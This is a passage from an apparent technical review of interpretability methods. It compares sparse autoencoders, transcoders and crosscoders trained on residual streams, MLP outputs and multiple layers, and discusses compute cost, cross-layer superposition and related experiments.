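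The extra latents are probably more useful than the lower error. Templeton and colleagues found that a dictionary tends to need to be larger to include latents for rarer concepts. Using the fourfold saving to add latents could therefore let the dictionary cover rarer concepts.

Better training methods can save nearly as much compute as choosing a site with narrower activations. About 65 percent of the latents in the largest Sonnet dictionary were dead, so training used 2.8 times as much compute per live latent as it would have with none dead. Gao and colleagues had only 7 percent dead latents among 16 million, mainly because they started the encoder and decoder with matching directions and added a loss term that trained the dead latents. The extra term increased compute by about 10 percent.

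### What cost does not explain

The MLP output is as narrow as the residual stream, so every formula above gives the same result for both. The same is true of transcoders. Ge and colleagues trained one for each MLP in GPT-2 Small, with 768-dimensional inputs and outputs and 24,576 latents, the same size as their autoencoders. Anthropic could have kept studying MLP layers without using more resources than the residual stream requires.

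Using a single layer saved much more compute than choosing a narrower site. In a 32-layer model, training one dictionary instead of 32 cuts compute by a factor of 32, compared with 3 or 4 for the narrower site. For Gemma Scope, which covers every layer of two models and some layers of a third, Google DeepMind (2024) used about 15 percent of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B and stored about 20 PiB of activations. Its successor for the Gemma 3 models required storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion parameters, according to Google DeepMind (2025).

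Teams with smaller budgets have to choose which layers and sites to cover. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 14 GPUs to train dictionaries for every layer of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B at three sites, all as wide as the residual stream. For Qwen3-8B, they released dictionaries only for the residual stream in the first nine layers, probably because of limited resources, since they describe full suites as "highly resource-intensive".

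Training a dictionary on one layer takes the same compute at any site of the same width, but at most other sites the dictionary captures less of the model's computation than one on the residual stream. A dictionary on the neurons of layer 16 covers only that layer's MLP. Covering the first 16 MLPs of Llama 3.1 8B would take 16 dictionaries on a total of 229,376 neurons, 56 times the width of the stream. If one dictionary on the stream could replace all 16, it would reduce the compute by far more than a factor of 4. Whether it could depends on how much of what the earlier layers computed is still readable in the stream.

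The stream may also need more latents than a single MLP does, because it holds the outputs of all the earlier layers. With equal amounts of training data, a dictionary on the stream takes less compute to train than one on the neurons only if it needs fewer than four times as many latents. If the training data also has to grow with the number of latents, at the rate Gao and colleagues found, that limit falls to about 2.4 times. A dictionary on the stream takes more compute than one on the MLP output if it needs any extra latents.

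There is little direct evidence on how many latents a dictionary needs for the residual stream. Gao and colleagues found that larger models in the GPT-4 family required more latents to reach the same error with the same number active, but those models differ in width and many other ways as well as depth. In Anthropic's April 2024 tests, residual stream and MLP neuron dictionaries of the same size performed about equally well at similar sparsity. This suggests the stream did not need many more latents than the neurons, but the model had only four layers, and the stream halfway through a large model contains the output of many more layers.

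## How features can be spread over several layers, and what the residual stream collects

In theory, much of what the earlier layers computed should still be readable in the residual stream halfway through a model, because later layers receive the output of earlier ones only through the stream, and if several layers compute a feature jointly, their contributions add up there.

### The only route from earlier to later layers

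If someone ran Llama 3.1 8B on a prompt, stopped after layer 16, and kept only each token's position and residual stream vector, the remaining 16 layers could still finish the run and make exactly the same prediction. Layer 17's attention uses those vectors, its MLP uses the updated vectors, and so on to the last layer. These layers have no other input. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states this as a proposition about standard transformers and calls the stream "the unique channel" between their components.

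This is true only of the vectors at all positions taken together. If a prompt has the word "parents" early on and its verb much later, an attention layer near the end of the model may copy the information that the subject is plural from the vector at "parents". Until then, the vector at the latest token might not contain that information. A dictionary processes one token's vector at a time, so researchers have to look at its latents across the whole prompt.

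Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, proved the same property and checked it on six models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters. They copied stream vectors from a run on one task into a run on another, at each layer in turn, and the second run's predictions then matched the first run's exactly. They also used the property to save memory. Language models normally store the keys and values that every attention layer computes for earlier tokens, which in Gemma 3 4B come to 69,632 numbers per token. Qasim and colleagues instead stored one stream vector of 2,560 numbers per token and recomputed the keys and values from it.

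The property follows from the architecture, so these experiments mainly confirm that the software matches the equations. The property gives no reason to prefer the middle of the model, because the proof also applies at layer 0, where the stream holds only the embedded text. That text determines the model's prediction, but nobody would expect a dictionary trained on embeddings to have a latent for sarcasm. Later layers can extract information through many nonlinear steps, whereas an autoencoder's encoder has only a weighted sum and a threshold. The dictionary therefore needs features that the model has already computed and given their own directions.

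Information can bypass an MLP, by contrast, because the stream carries it to later layers whether or not the MLP responds to it. If layer 3 has detected Arabic script, layer 20 can read that directly. A dictionary on the neurons of layer 16 might have no latent for Arabic script even though the model is using the feature at that depth. Elhage and colleagues call such direct connections "virtual weights" and calculate them by multiplying the output weights of one layer by the input weights of any later layer.

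### What a snapshot leaves out

The stream at one depth contains everything the later layers will receive, but it doesn't record what each earlier layer contributed, because many different sets of contributions have the same sum. If the stream contains a feature at strength 1.0, one MLP may have written all of it, or two may have written 0.6 and 0.4. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) describes this as a limitation for the model too, because features from earlier layers remain in the sum but a later layer cannot selectively reread the output of, say, layer 3.

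Templeton and colleagues give an example of what one can and can't see in such a snapshot. They had Sonnet complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, then switched latents off one at a time to find which ones mattered for the answer "Sacramento". The five with the largest effects represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. These look like the intermediate steps of the reasoning. A single dictionary found all of them, but it could not show which layers had computed each one.

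The stream may also have lost some information before the layer where someone examines it. Information stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it by writing its negative, and Elhage and colleagues found hints that some components do this. For example, some neurons have output weights that point almost opposite to their input weights, so they may delete what they detect.

Dao, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case of later heads cancelling what an earlier head wrote. In a four-layer model, an attention head in the first layer writes a vector that seems to carry information about token position, and the vector stays in the stream at about full strength until the end of the second layer. Six heads in the third layer then together write −0.90 times the same vector (the median over 300 prompts). When the researchers subtracted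 the first head's output from what these six heads copy, the heads largely stopped cancelling it. A dictionary trained halfway through this model could still have captured the vector, but one trained a layer later would have missed it.

This is one head in one very small model, so it is weak evidence of how much a large model erases before its midpoint. The information may also survive, since a layer can move it to another direction before clearing the first one.

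The residual stream at one layer also lacks whatever later layers will add. For some prompts, Templeton and colleagues found that the most influential latents mainly related to the model's input or output and showed no interesting intermediate steps. They suspected that most of the relevant computation happened before or after the middle layer. In preliminary work, dictionaries for other layers did reveal intermediate steps of other computations.

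### Models with several streams

Some recent models no longer have a single residual stream. With hyper-connections, a model keeps several vectors per token, which usually start as identical copies. Each attention or MLP layer takes a weighted mix of these vectors as its input and adds its output back to each with a separate weight. A small matrix also mixes the vectors together at every step. Xie, Wei and colleagues at DeepSeek stabilised this design in *mHC* (2025) by constraining the matrix so that repeated mixing doesn't make signals grow or shrink uncontrollably. DeepSeek then used the stabilised design in a released family of models, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

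In a model with several residual streams, each layer affects later layers only through those streams, so a complete snapshot must include all of them. With four streams of width D, the snapshot has 4D entries, as many as an MLP in the original transformer design has neurons. A sparse autoencoder trained on the full snapshot would therefore lose the advantage of needing less compute, which was Anthropic's first reason for choosing the residual stream.

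A dictionary on only one of the streams might be enough if the model mostly uses that one. In *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026) found that small four-stream models did mostly use one stream. It supplied most of the input to each layer and received most of the output, and from layer 4 onward it also held most of the interpretable features they recovered. Starting the streams slightly different from one another reduced the imbalance and improved the models' predictions. Models trained with this change may therefore have features spread more evenly across the streams.

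*Multi-Stream Residual Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines a 337-million-parameter model that predicts masked tokens and has two residual streams. Through the middle layers, attention and the MLPs mostly use one stream, while the other preserves an early state of the token. Replacing the preserved stream at layer 8 with its state after the first MLP raised the prediction loss by at most 0.006, so any changes to that stream between those two points had little effect on prediction. A dictionary trained only on the active stream could miss what the model stores in the other one.

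Attention residuals change the architecture further. As *Depth Memory* (2026) explains, each layer's input is a weighted average of the earlier layers' outputs, and each layer learns its own way of setting the weights. To save memory, models can sum the outputs within groups of layers and apply the weights to those sums instead. The 80-billion-parameter model in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) does this with groups of four transformer blocks. Halfway through a 32-block model of this kind, capturing the full state would take five vectors per token: the embedding and four group sums. The case for one site in the middle therefore depends on an architecture that Claude 3 Sonnet evidently had but some new models don't.

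### Why layers might share a feature

In ordinary superposition, a feature corresponds to a combination of neurons within one MLP. In cross-layer superposition, the combination includes neurons from several MLPs, so no layer computes the feature alone. Templeton and colleagues describe such features as "smeared" across layers. They ask whether it would make a difference in GPT-2 if a feature were in the 17th MLP or the 18th.

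Chris Olah of Anthropic argued in the July 2024 notes that large models have far more layers than they need for most computations. A model might have 100 layers while a typical circuit takes fewer than ten steps, which leaves more than ten layers per step on average. For gradient descent, which adjusts a model's weights in small steps to reduce its loss, neighbouring layers are then nearly parallel. Little in training therefore favours putting all the neurons for one step in the same layer.

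Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, make the same point with a diagram of two successive layers as "almost parallel branches". A little algebra shows why. Let r be the stream vector, and let f and g be the functions that two successive MLPs compute. Leaving out attention, the stream after both is

r + f(r) + g(r + f(r))

The second MLP reads r + f(r) instead of r. If the part it responds to is nearly the same in both, the result is close to

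r + f(r) + g(r)

which is exactly what one MLP containing both sets of neurons would produce. Moving a neuron from one of the two layers to the other would then hardly change the model's output. The approximation fails when the second MLP needs something the first has just computed, as in consecutive steps of one circuit. It works best for neurons that contribute to the same step.

This argument shows that training puts little pressure against spreading, but not that spreading is common. A shortage of neurons could encourage it. Shi and colleagues review results showing that, for certain families of yes-or-no tasks with sparse inputs, a fixed-depth network that can compute every task in the family needs more width than a layer that only stores the answers. An MLP might therefore run out of neurons for computing features before the residual stream runs out of room to store them, and neurons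 in neighbouring layers could do some of the computing.

Joint computation is easily confused with persistence, in which one layer computes a feature and the stream carries it through many more. Lindsey and colleagues give an invented example that includes both. Two features are present in the stream at five successive depths, and two neighbouring MLPs together combine them into a third feature, which appears at the last three depths. Separate dictionaries at each depth would need 13 latents for these three features (2 × 5 + 3), ten of them copies. The duplication would be almost as bad if a single MLP had computed the third feature.

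*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) defines cross-layer superposition differently, as a few features that are active together at several layers and encode one concept. This definition describes the activations but doesn't specify which neurons did the computing, so cross-layer superposition could occur without any joint computation.

Amplification can also be confused with parallel computation. Suppose the stream contains a feature at 0.6 after one MLP and at 1.0 after the next. The two MLPs may have computed it in parallel, or the first may have computed it and the second strengthened it. Lindsey and colleagues say that telling these apart would probably require analyzing the circuit. For instance, one could remove the first MLP's 0.6 and rerun the second. If the second still writes its 0.4, it was computing the feature independently, and if the 0.4 disappears, it was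 amplifying.

### A network in which no MLP holds the answer

A toy construction shows that cross-layer superposition is at least possible. The network has only MLPs and a residual stream. Its inputs are d features, each of which is either on or off, and rarely on. Its task is to compute the AND of every pair, which gives about d²/2 outputs. A single MLP can do this approximately with only d neurons.

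With d = 10,000 inputs, there are about 50 million pairs. Each input is connected to a random tenth of the 10,000 neurons. Each neuron counts how many of its inputs are on, subtracts 1, and sets negative results to zero, so it outputs 0 when one input is on and 1 when two are. Any two inputs share about 100 neurons, and the average output of those neurons is the readout for the pair. If only those two inputs are on, the readout is 1. If only one of them is on, together with some third input, about ten of the 100 neurons are also connected to the third input and output 1, so the readout is about 0.1.

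We can now divide the stream into two perpendicular parts, one for the inputs and one for the outputs, and assign each neuron at random to one of 20 successive MLPs. Every MLP reads only the input part and writes only to the output part, so no MLP affects what the next one reads. The network computes exactly what it did when all the neurons were in one layer, but each MLP has only about five of the 100 neurons for any pair.

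The five neurons for an AND in a single MLP are too few to compute it reliably. When two inputs are on, about 20,000 pairs contain exactly one of them, and the readout for each of these pairs should be near zero. With only five neurons, well over 100 of these readouts would wrongly be 0.6 or more, because three of the five neurons respond by accident fairly often. With all 100 neurons, this almost never happens. Getting the full readout from the neurons, before their outputs are added together in the stream, requires combining neurons from all 20 MLPs. After the last MLP, each AND is a single direction in the stream, where one dictionary could in principle find it.

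The construction does not show that trained models work this way, because it uses hand-chosen weights and assumes that the output part of the stream is wide enough to keep the neurons' contributions separate. A circuit in a real model would be better evidence if its operations could not be assigned to any single MLP.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes representational superposition from computational superposition, and only the second can be spread over layers in the sense meant here. Representational superposition stores features that the model has already computed as overlapping directions in one space of activations, such as the residual stream at a given layer. It doesn't matter how many layers helped to write them there. Computational superposition uses a limited number of neurons to compute a larger number of features. Researchers who train dictionaries on individual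 MLPs have to deal with this second kind, whatever they call it.

In their September 2026 survey, Shi and colleagues found no published bound on how many features a network can hold across layers. The known bounds apply to one representation of a given width. Adding up the neurons of several MLPs doesn't give that width, because the later MLPs depend on the earlier ones and everything they pass on has to fit into the much narrower residual stream. To derive a bound across layers, someone would first have to define the joint representation it applies to.

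### What adding the contributions gains

The residual stream adds together the parts of a feature that different layers write, but it also collects everything else they write. Suppose two MLPs write 0.6 and 0.4 of a feature in the same direction, which add up to 1.0 in the stream. Each MLP also writes other features that overlap with this direction and disturb the reading by a typical amount of 0.3. If the disturbances are independent, their squares add, so the disturbances from two MLPs have a combined typical size of √(0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.42, and those from twelve MLPs have a combined typical size of 0.3 × √12 = 1.04.

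| Where one reads the feature | Signal | Interference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First MLP's output | 0.6 | 0.30 | 2.0 |
| Second MLP's output | 0.4 | 0.30 | 1.3 |
| Sum of the two outputs | 1.0 | 0.42 | 2.4 |
| Stream with twelve such writes | 1.0 | 1.04 | 1.0 |

Adding the two outputs raises the ratio of signal to disturbance, because the signals add in full while the disturbances partly cancel. But the stream also contains ten writes that contribute nothing to this feature, and they reduce the ratio to less than half its value for the first MLP alone. Even one unrelated write would lower it to 1.9. A simple readout along the feature's direction would therefore usually work less well on the stream than on an MLP's output.

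A dictionary can do better because most of this interference comes from other features rather than random noise. These features recur across many texts and can have latents of their own, so the encoder can learn weights that avoid them. For example, if one feature has the direction (1, 0) and a common second feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8), a readout along (1, 0) picks up 0.6 of the second feature. The weights (1, −0.75) still give 1 for the first feature but exactly 0 for the second. However, this weight vector is 25 percent longer, so any disturbance the dictionary hasn't learned may affect the readout more.

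With more features than dimensions, an encoder can't avoid all of them in this way. The threshold removes many of the small overlaps that remain if few features are on at once. Shi and colleagues give a simple case in which two features share a single dimension. Any purely linear readout leaves at least half the variance of each feature unexplained, but a readout with a ReLU recovers nearly all of that variance if the features are rare enough.

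In the twelve-write example, a dictionary would have to account for five-sixths of the variance of the interference to bring the ratio back to 2.4. Accounting for half would bring it to 1.4. The share of variance explained by the Sonnet dictionaries is measured over the whole activation, so we can't tell from it how much of the interference with any particular feature they removed.

A dictionary on one MLP's output could reduce interference in the same way, so the ratios of 2.0 and 1.3 also understate what is possible there. But it can't recover the part of the feature that the other MLP wrote. Two separate dictionaries might each find a weaker version of the feature, and researchers would have to work out that the two latents belong together. The stream's advantage is therefore largest when each layer's share is too weak or too ambiguous to recognise by itself. If most features come mainly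 from one layer, the advantage is small and the stream's extra interference matters more.

### Where the remedy stops

Templeton and colleagues thought that a dictionary at a given layer may be enough to untangle features that earlier layers computed jointly. But they expected features partly represented in later layers to remain "impossible to properly interpret", and they called the underlying problem "very fundamental".

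The features a dictionary finds halfway through a joint computation depend on how far the model's final ratio of signal to interference exceeds what it needs. In the AND network, the signal grows in proportion to the number of MLPs that have written to the stream, and the random part of the interference grows with the square root of that number. The ratio between them reaches half its final value after five of the 20 MLPs and 71 percent after ten. With 100 neurons per pair, the stream after ten MLPs would hold a usable answer at about half strength. A network with far fewer neurons per pair might need nearly all of its layers to produce a usable answer, and the activations used to train a dictionary before then would contain many half-computed values that match no finished feature.

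The share of features that are only partly computed at the midpoint depends on how many layers each feature takes to compute. Suppose a model has 100 layers, and each feature takes ten consecutive layers, with every starting layer equally likely. At the midpoint, about 45 percent of features are finished, 10 percent are partly computed, and 45 percent have not been started. If each feature takes only two layers, the partly computed share falls to 1 percent. In both examples, a sparse autoencoder at the midpoint misses far more features because their computation hasn't started than because it is only partly done, though real models don't distribute their features this evenly.

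If the dictionary were moved to a later layer, more features would be complete by that point, but there would be more interference, and more layers could already have erased features that are no longer needed. The move also wouldn't help with transcoders for individual MLPs, which cross-layer superposition makes harder to use. A transcoder on one MLP would learn to predict 0.6 of a feature and a transcoder on the next would learn to predict 0.4, but neither would show that the two parts belong to the same feature.

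## Experiments with dictionaries trained on several layers at once

In theory, several layers could compute a feature jointly. To test whether this happens in trained models, researchers have trained dictionaries on many layers at once. The most influential design is the crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in October 2024. Each crosscoder latent has one activation per token, but separate encoder weights and a separate decoder direction for each layer.

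### The crosscoder's equations

Write x(l) for the activation vector at layer l, with l running from 1 to L. The encoder adds up evidence from all the layers:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ(1) · x(1) + wᵢ(2) · x(2) + … + wᵢ(L) · x(L) + bᵢ)

The decoder rebuilds each layer from these same activations:

x̂(l) = c(l) + f₁d₁(l) + f₂d₂(l) + …

Training minimises the squared errors, summed over layers, plus a penalty on activity:

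Σₗ ‖x(l) − x̂(l)‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ (‖dᵢ(1)‖ + ‖dᵢ(2)‖ + … + ‖dᵢ(L)‖)

In a crosscoder, a latent's direction can change from layer to layer, so a feature counts as the same in two layers if it is active on the same tokens. Yun and colleagues' BERT dictionary required the feature to have the same direction in both layers.

Anthropic's penalty adds up the lengths of a latent's directions at each layer. A more obvious choice would be to join the directions into one long vector and penalise its length. Suppose one latent has a direction of length 1 at a single layer, and another has directions of length 0.5 at four layers. The joined vectors both have length 1, but the sums are 1 and 2, so Anthropic's penalty is twice as large for the latent that is spread out. Four separate autoencoders with a copy of that latent each would have the same total penalty, which makes the crosscoder's loss comparable with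 theirs. The penalty also doesn't favour latents that span many layers, so if a crosscoder learns them, it does so for some other reason.

### One crosscoder against 18 autoencoders

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the residual stream at every layer of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 autoencoders, one per layer. They rescaled each layer's activations so that all layers counted about equally, and for each compute budget they searched for the best number of latents and training steps.

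With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a substantially lower loss, because it didn't need duplicate latents for persistent features. But each crosscoder latent has weights for all 18 layers, so with equal totals the crosscoder needs 18 times as much compute per training token. The better use of latents made up for most of this, but at large budgets the crosscoder still needed about twice the compute to reach the same loss.

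The crosscoder's advantage looks larger if one counts active latents across all 18 layers, because it needs far fewer than the autoencoders to reach a given error. Part of this gap comes from the counting method, since a feature that persists through ten layers counts once for the crosscoder and up to ten times for the autoencoders.

The lower loss is good evidence that neighbouring layers contain much of the same information. It is much weaker evidence that they compute jointly, because features that persist from one layer to the next would lower the loss just as much.

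Lindsey and colleagues also tried limiting each latent to a window of neighbouring layers, hoping to keep most of the benefit with less compute. The loss improved roughly linearly as the window grew from one layer to all 18. If most features spanned three or four layers, a window of that size should have captured most of the gain, so features seem to have no typical span. In another variant, each latent read from one layer and reconstructed that layer and all later ones. This variant needed three to four times as many latents as the full crosscoder to reach the same loss.

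### Gradual formation and drifting directions

The length of a latent's decoder direction at each layer shows how much the latent contributes there. In a random sample of 50 latents, most peaked at one layer and weakened on either side. The drop was sometimes sudden but more often gradual, and many latents still contributed noticeably at most or all layers.

The weakening after the peak may be partly an artefact of scaling. The norm of the residual stream usually grows with depth, and Lindsey and colleagues rescaled each layer separately. A feature of constant strength would therefore appear to weaken in later layers, even if no layer removed any of it. The gradual rise before the peak is harder to explain this way, because the growth of the stream would make a feature look weaker there too.

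The directions were much more stable from layer to layer than chance would predict, but they drifted substantially, even across layers where the latent remained strong. Lindsey and colleagues took this drift as a sign that the stream does not passively relay these features. They called the features' gradual formation "definitely consistent" with cross-layer superposition but did not treat it as proof, because amplification would look the same.

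Correlation could also produce a gradual rise. Suppose a latent is active on the names of capital cities, but the model first identifies them as capitals at layer 8. At layer 2, the stream holds little more than the identity of the tokens. The crosscoder can still reduce its error there by adding the average layer 2 vector for those names whenever the latent is active. The latent would then have a decoder direction at layer 2, before the model has identified the names as capitals, and this direction would differ from the one at layer 8.

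In a smaller experiment on a single MLP, Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder that took the residual stream just before the MLP as input and reconstructed both that stream and the MLP's output. The latents fell into three clear groups: some contributed only to the stream, some only to the MLP's output, and some to both. The output-only latents are presumably features that the MLP had just computed. One of them responded to words for uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional", and its main inputs were latents for particular words of that kind.

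For the latents that contributed to both, the two directions were only weakly aligned on average. MLPs therefore seem to rewrite many existing features along new directions without otherwise changing them. This would explain the drift, and it would also spread a feature's contribution over several layers even if a single layer had computed it.

### One dictionary shared by all layers

In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Tim Lawson and three colleagues at the University of Bristol trained one ordinary autoencoder on residual stream vectors from all layers, treating each layer's vector as a separate training example. Each latent has the same direction at every layer but a separate activation at each, so one can see at which layers it is active for a given token.

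They had first tried joining the vectors from all layers into one long vector, which is essentially what a crosscoder does. They thought this might better capture cross-layer superposition, but dropped it because each latent would have only one activation for the whole model, so they couldn't follow it from layer to layer.

Since the residual stream preserves information, they expected latents to switch on at some layer and stay on. Across 10 million tokens, most latents were active at several layers. But for any one token, a latent was usually active at just one layer, and that layer varied between tokens.

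Two ratios measure how latents' activity is spread over the layers. The first divides a typical latent's spread by the spread for all latents together. It would be 0 if each latent were active at only one layer and 100 percent if all latents had the same average layer. It ranged from 54 to 88 percent and broadly rose with model size. The second divides a latent's spread on a single token by its spread over all tokens. A latent active at layer 3 on half its tokens and at layer 9 on the other half would score 0, and one equally active at both layers on every token would score 100 percent. This ratio was only about 1 to 10 percent.

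Feature directions that drift between layers would explain this. If a feature's direction changes between layers 5 and 8, an autoencoder with fixed directions has to use different latents for it at the two layers. To test this, Lawson and colleagues applied a "tuned lens", a set of previously trained linear maps that translate each layer's vectors into the coordinates of the last layer. On single tokens, latent activity became somewhat more spread out across layers, but the overall pattern remained the same. However, the tuned lens was built to predict the model's output, so it may not undo the drift of individual features.

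The sparsity rule could also cause the short lifetimes. The autoencoder kept only the 32 strongest latents at each layer, so a feature could keep its strength and still drop out when later layers added stronger ones. The short lifetimes are therefore not good evidence that the features disappear.

Attempts to match features across layers using separately trained autoencoders have given conflicting results. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024), a feature counts as passed on if its activations have a correlation of at least 0.95 with those of some latent at the next layer. By this standard, more than half of the features appear or disappear at each layer, and in later layers 80 percent do. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) cites a finding by Balagansky and colleagues that most features in the residual stream stay relatively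 unchanged across layers. The higher turnover probably overstates how much the model's features change between layers, because a threshold of 0.95 is strict and two autoencoders trained separately can divide the same information into latents differently.

### Which layers a crosscoder latent depends on

A crosscoder latent can help reconstruct eight layers while getting nearly all its information from one. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in crosscoders with 16,384 latents, trained on the residual stream at eight middle layers in each of four models.

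They score each latent in two ways. For each score, they take one number per layer, add up the eight numbers and divide by the largest, so the result runs from 1 (a single layer) to 8 (all layers equally). For "norm coherence", the number is the length of the latent's decoder vector for that layer. For "functional coherence", they set only that layer's activations to zero at the crosscoder's input and record the relative change in the latent's activation.

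A latent whose direction has length 1.0 at one layer and 0.9 at the other seven has a norm coherence of 7.3. If removing layer 3 changes its activation by 80 percent, removing layer 4 by 40 percent, and removing any of the other six by 5 percent, the changes add up to 1.5. Dividing by the largest change, 0.8, gives a functional coherence of about 1.9.

The latents in the crosscoder on Pythia-410M were, on average, close to this invented one, with a norm coherence of more than 7 and a functional coherence of about 2. The lengths of the decoder directions, which Anthropic had used to judge how far latents spread, are therefore a poor guide to how many layers a latent reads.

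Demou and colleagues conclude that standard crosscoders largely fail to find cross-layer features. That is a fair criticism of the crosscoder, but it does not show that the model's features are confined to two layers. If a feature persists unchanged through all eight layers, the encoder can read it from one of them and does not need the others. In one of their examples, from a dictionary trained on Gemma 2 2B, a latent for digits reads one layer (functional coherence 1.0) but helps reconstruct most of the eight (norm coherence 5.8), presumably because the residual stream carries the token's identity through all of them.

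Their redesign, the fmxcoder, adds factorisation and masking. A standard crosscoder learns each latent's weights at each layer independently, while an fmxcoder builds them all from three smaller shared arrays, so latents draw on a common set of patterns across layers. Masking gives each layer's input a 5 percent chance of being set to zero during training, and the fmxcoder must still rebuild all eight layers. About a third of tokens have at least one layer missing, so a latent that relies on a single layer often fails.

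The table shows the F1 score, in percent, for classifying texts from latents, averaged over six tasks such as recognising a news topic or a programming language.

| Model | Separate autoencoders | Crosscoder | fmxcoder without masking | fmxcoder with masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
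| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

Both versions of the fmxcoder, masked and unmasked, beat the separate autoencoders and the standard crosscoder on every model. Their squared reconstruction error was roughly 25 to 50 percent lower than the crosscoder's, although on Gemma 2 2B the separate autoencoders had a lower error (1.58, against 2.03 for the unmasked fmxcoder). A language model judged 3 to 13 times as many latents to have a coherent meaning in the masked fmxcoders as in the crosscoders.

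Functional coherence roughly doubled, but only with masking. The version without masking stayed at about 2 but had the best F1 scores, so the improvement in classification can't have come from latents that depend on more layers. The doubling is also weak evidence about the language model. Masking penalizes latents that rely on one layer, so the dictionary learned latents that use several, which is possible for any feature that can be read from more than one layer.

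### How much a linear map carries forward

Another approach is to measure how much of the residual stream at a later layer a linear map can predict from an earlier layer. Whatever the map fails to predict must come from nonlinear computation between the two layers or from other tokens.

Szablewski and Masiak (2025), in *Activation Transport Operators*, tested how well individual features can be predicted from the residual stream at an earlier layer. They fitted a map from the stream at one layer to the stream k layers later, at the same token. For each latent of an autoencoder at the later layer, they projected the true and predicted vectors onto the latent's direction and calculated R², the share of variance that the prediction explains. Over short distances, a significant number of features had an R² above 0.95. The number fell as the distance grew and was generally lower in later layers,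 even over short distances.

Replacing the residual stream with the map's prediction at five positions in each 256-token sequence raised perplexity much less than setting the same vectors to zero. The increase was less than 1.2 percent as large when the map predicted across fewer than five layers, and 7.1 percent as large across ten. The experiment covered only one model, and the map could not use earlier tokens, so it missed any information that attention had moved between positions.

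Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, used the same kind of map to change what an autoencoder learns. Between selected layers of Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 9B, they fitted a linear map with an offset and trained the later layer's autoencoder only on the remainder:

r = x(later) − A x(earlier) − c

They report that the maps alone explained a large fraction of the variance at the later layer in both models, and that in Gemma the average R² fell as the layers got further apart. An ordinary autoencoder at the later layer would use latents to relearn the part that the maps can predict.

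The method rebuilds the stream at the later layer by applying the map to the earlier layer's reconstruction and adding the new autoencoder's output. In Pythia, it explained less of the variance than ordinary autoencoders did (78 to 86 percent, against 82 to 90 percent), but preserved the model's predictions better when each autoencoder received undisturbed activations. In Gemma, replacing all the selected layers one after another in a single run raised the prediction loss by 0.74 to 1.09 with the new method, depending on how far apart the layers were, and by 1.59 to 2.37 with ordinary autoencoders. In Pythia, however, ordinary autoencoders did better in such runs when few latents were active, and were usually better for removing a misleading attribute from a classifier without harming it.

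These results support training on a single layer of the residual stream, mainly because features persist across layers. If a linear map can predict much of the stream several layers later, a dictionary trained on one layer covers a good part of what dictionaries at nearby layers would find, even if no two layers compute a feature together.

### Persistence, amplification and joint computation

Take again a feature that reaches 1.0 in the stream after two successive MLPs. If it merely persists, the first MLP writes all of it. In the other two cases the first writes 0.6 and the second adds 0.4, either in response to the first MLP's share (amplification) or independently of it (joint computation). If the feature's direction stays fixed and other features don't interfere, each method would give these readings:

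| Method | Persistence | Amplification | Joint computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder on the stream: length of the decoder direction | Constant | Rises | Rises |
| Multi-layer autoencoder: activation at each layer | Constant | Rises | Rises |
| Masking a layer of the crosscoder's input | Depends on the layers the encoder reads | Same | Same |
| Linear map from the first layer to the second | R² near 1 | R² near 1 | R² near 1 if the two shares rise and fall together |
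| Dictionary on MLP outputs | 1.0, then 0 | 0.6, then 0.4 | 0.6, then 0.4 |
| Removing the feature after the first MLP and rerunning the second | Second writes 0 | Second writes 0 | Second writes 0.4 |

The first two methods can separate persistence from a change in strength, at least in this idealised case. The linear map can't, because it can multiply 0.6 by 1.67. An autoencoder trained on the remainder would therefore miss an amplified feature, and possibly a jointly computed one. The map separates all three cases from a feature that the second MLP computes from scratch, unless that feature is a linear combination of earlier ones. Szablewski and Masiak acknowledge this exception and expect their method to undercount new features as a result.

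When a dictionary is trained on MLP outputs, a latent can't span several layers merely because its feature persists in the residual stream, since each output contains only what that MLP adds. Cross-layer transcoders are trained this way. Their latents read the stream at one layer and help predict the MLP outputs at that layer and later ones. In two open models, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that latents unlike any single neuron generally had more than 80 percent of their decoder length in later layers. Later MLPs evidently write a good deal that is predictable from an earlier layer, but they may be amplifying a feature, rewriting it in a new direction, or computing the next step from it.

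*Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) comes closer to the individual computation with a test on layer 8 of Pythia-160M. The test encodes the residual stream before and after the MLP with the same autoencoder, so the difference in a latent's activation is the MLP's effect on it. It then removes one component of the MLP's output at a time to find which caused the change. This separates persistence from the other two cases. But because the test removes each component after the MLP has computed it, it doesn't show whether the MLP was responding to an existing copy of the feature.

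Only the last test in the table separates amplification from joint computation. The crosscoder, multi-layer autoencoder and linear-map experiments did not include it, so they don't show how common joint computation is in trained language models. The test is also difficult in practice because one must remove the feature completely. If the first MLP's 0.6 lies partly along a direction that the dictionary missed, the second MLP may respond to what is left, and amplification would look like joint computation.

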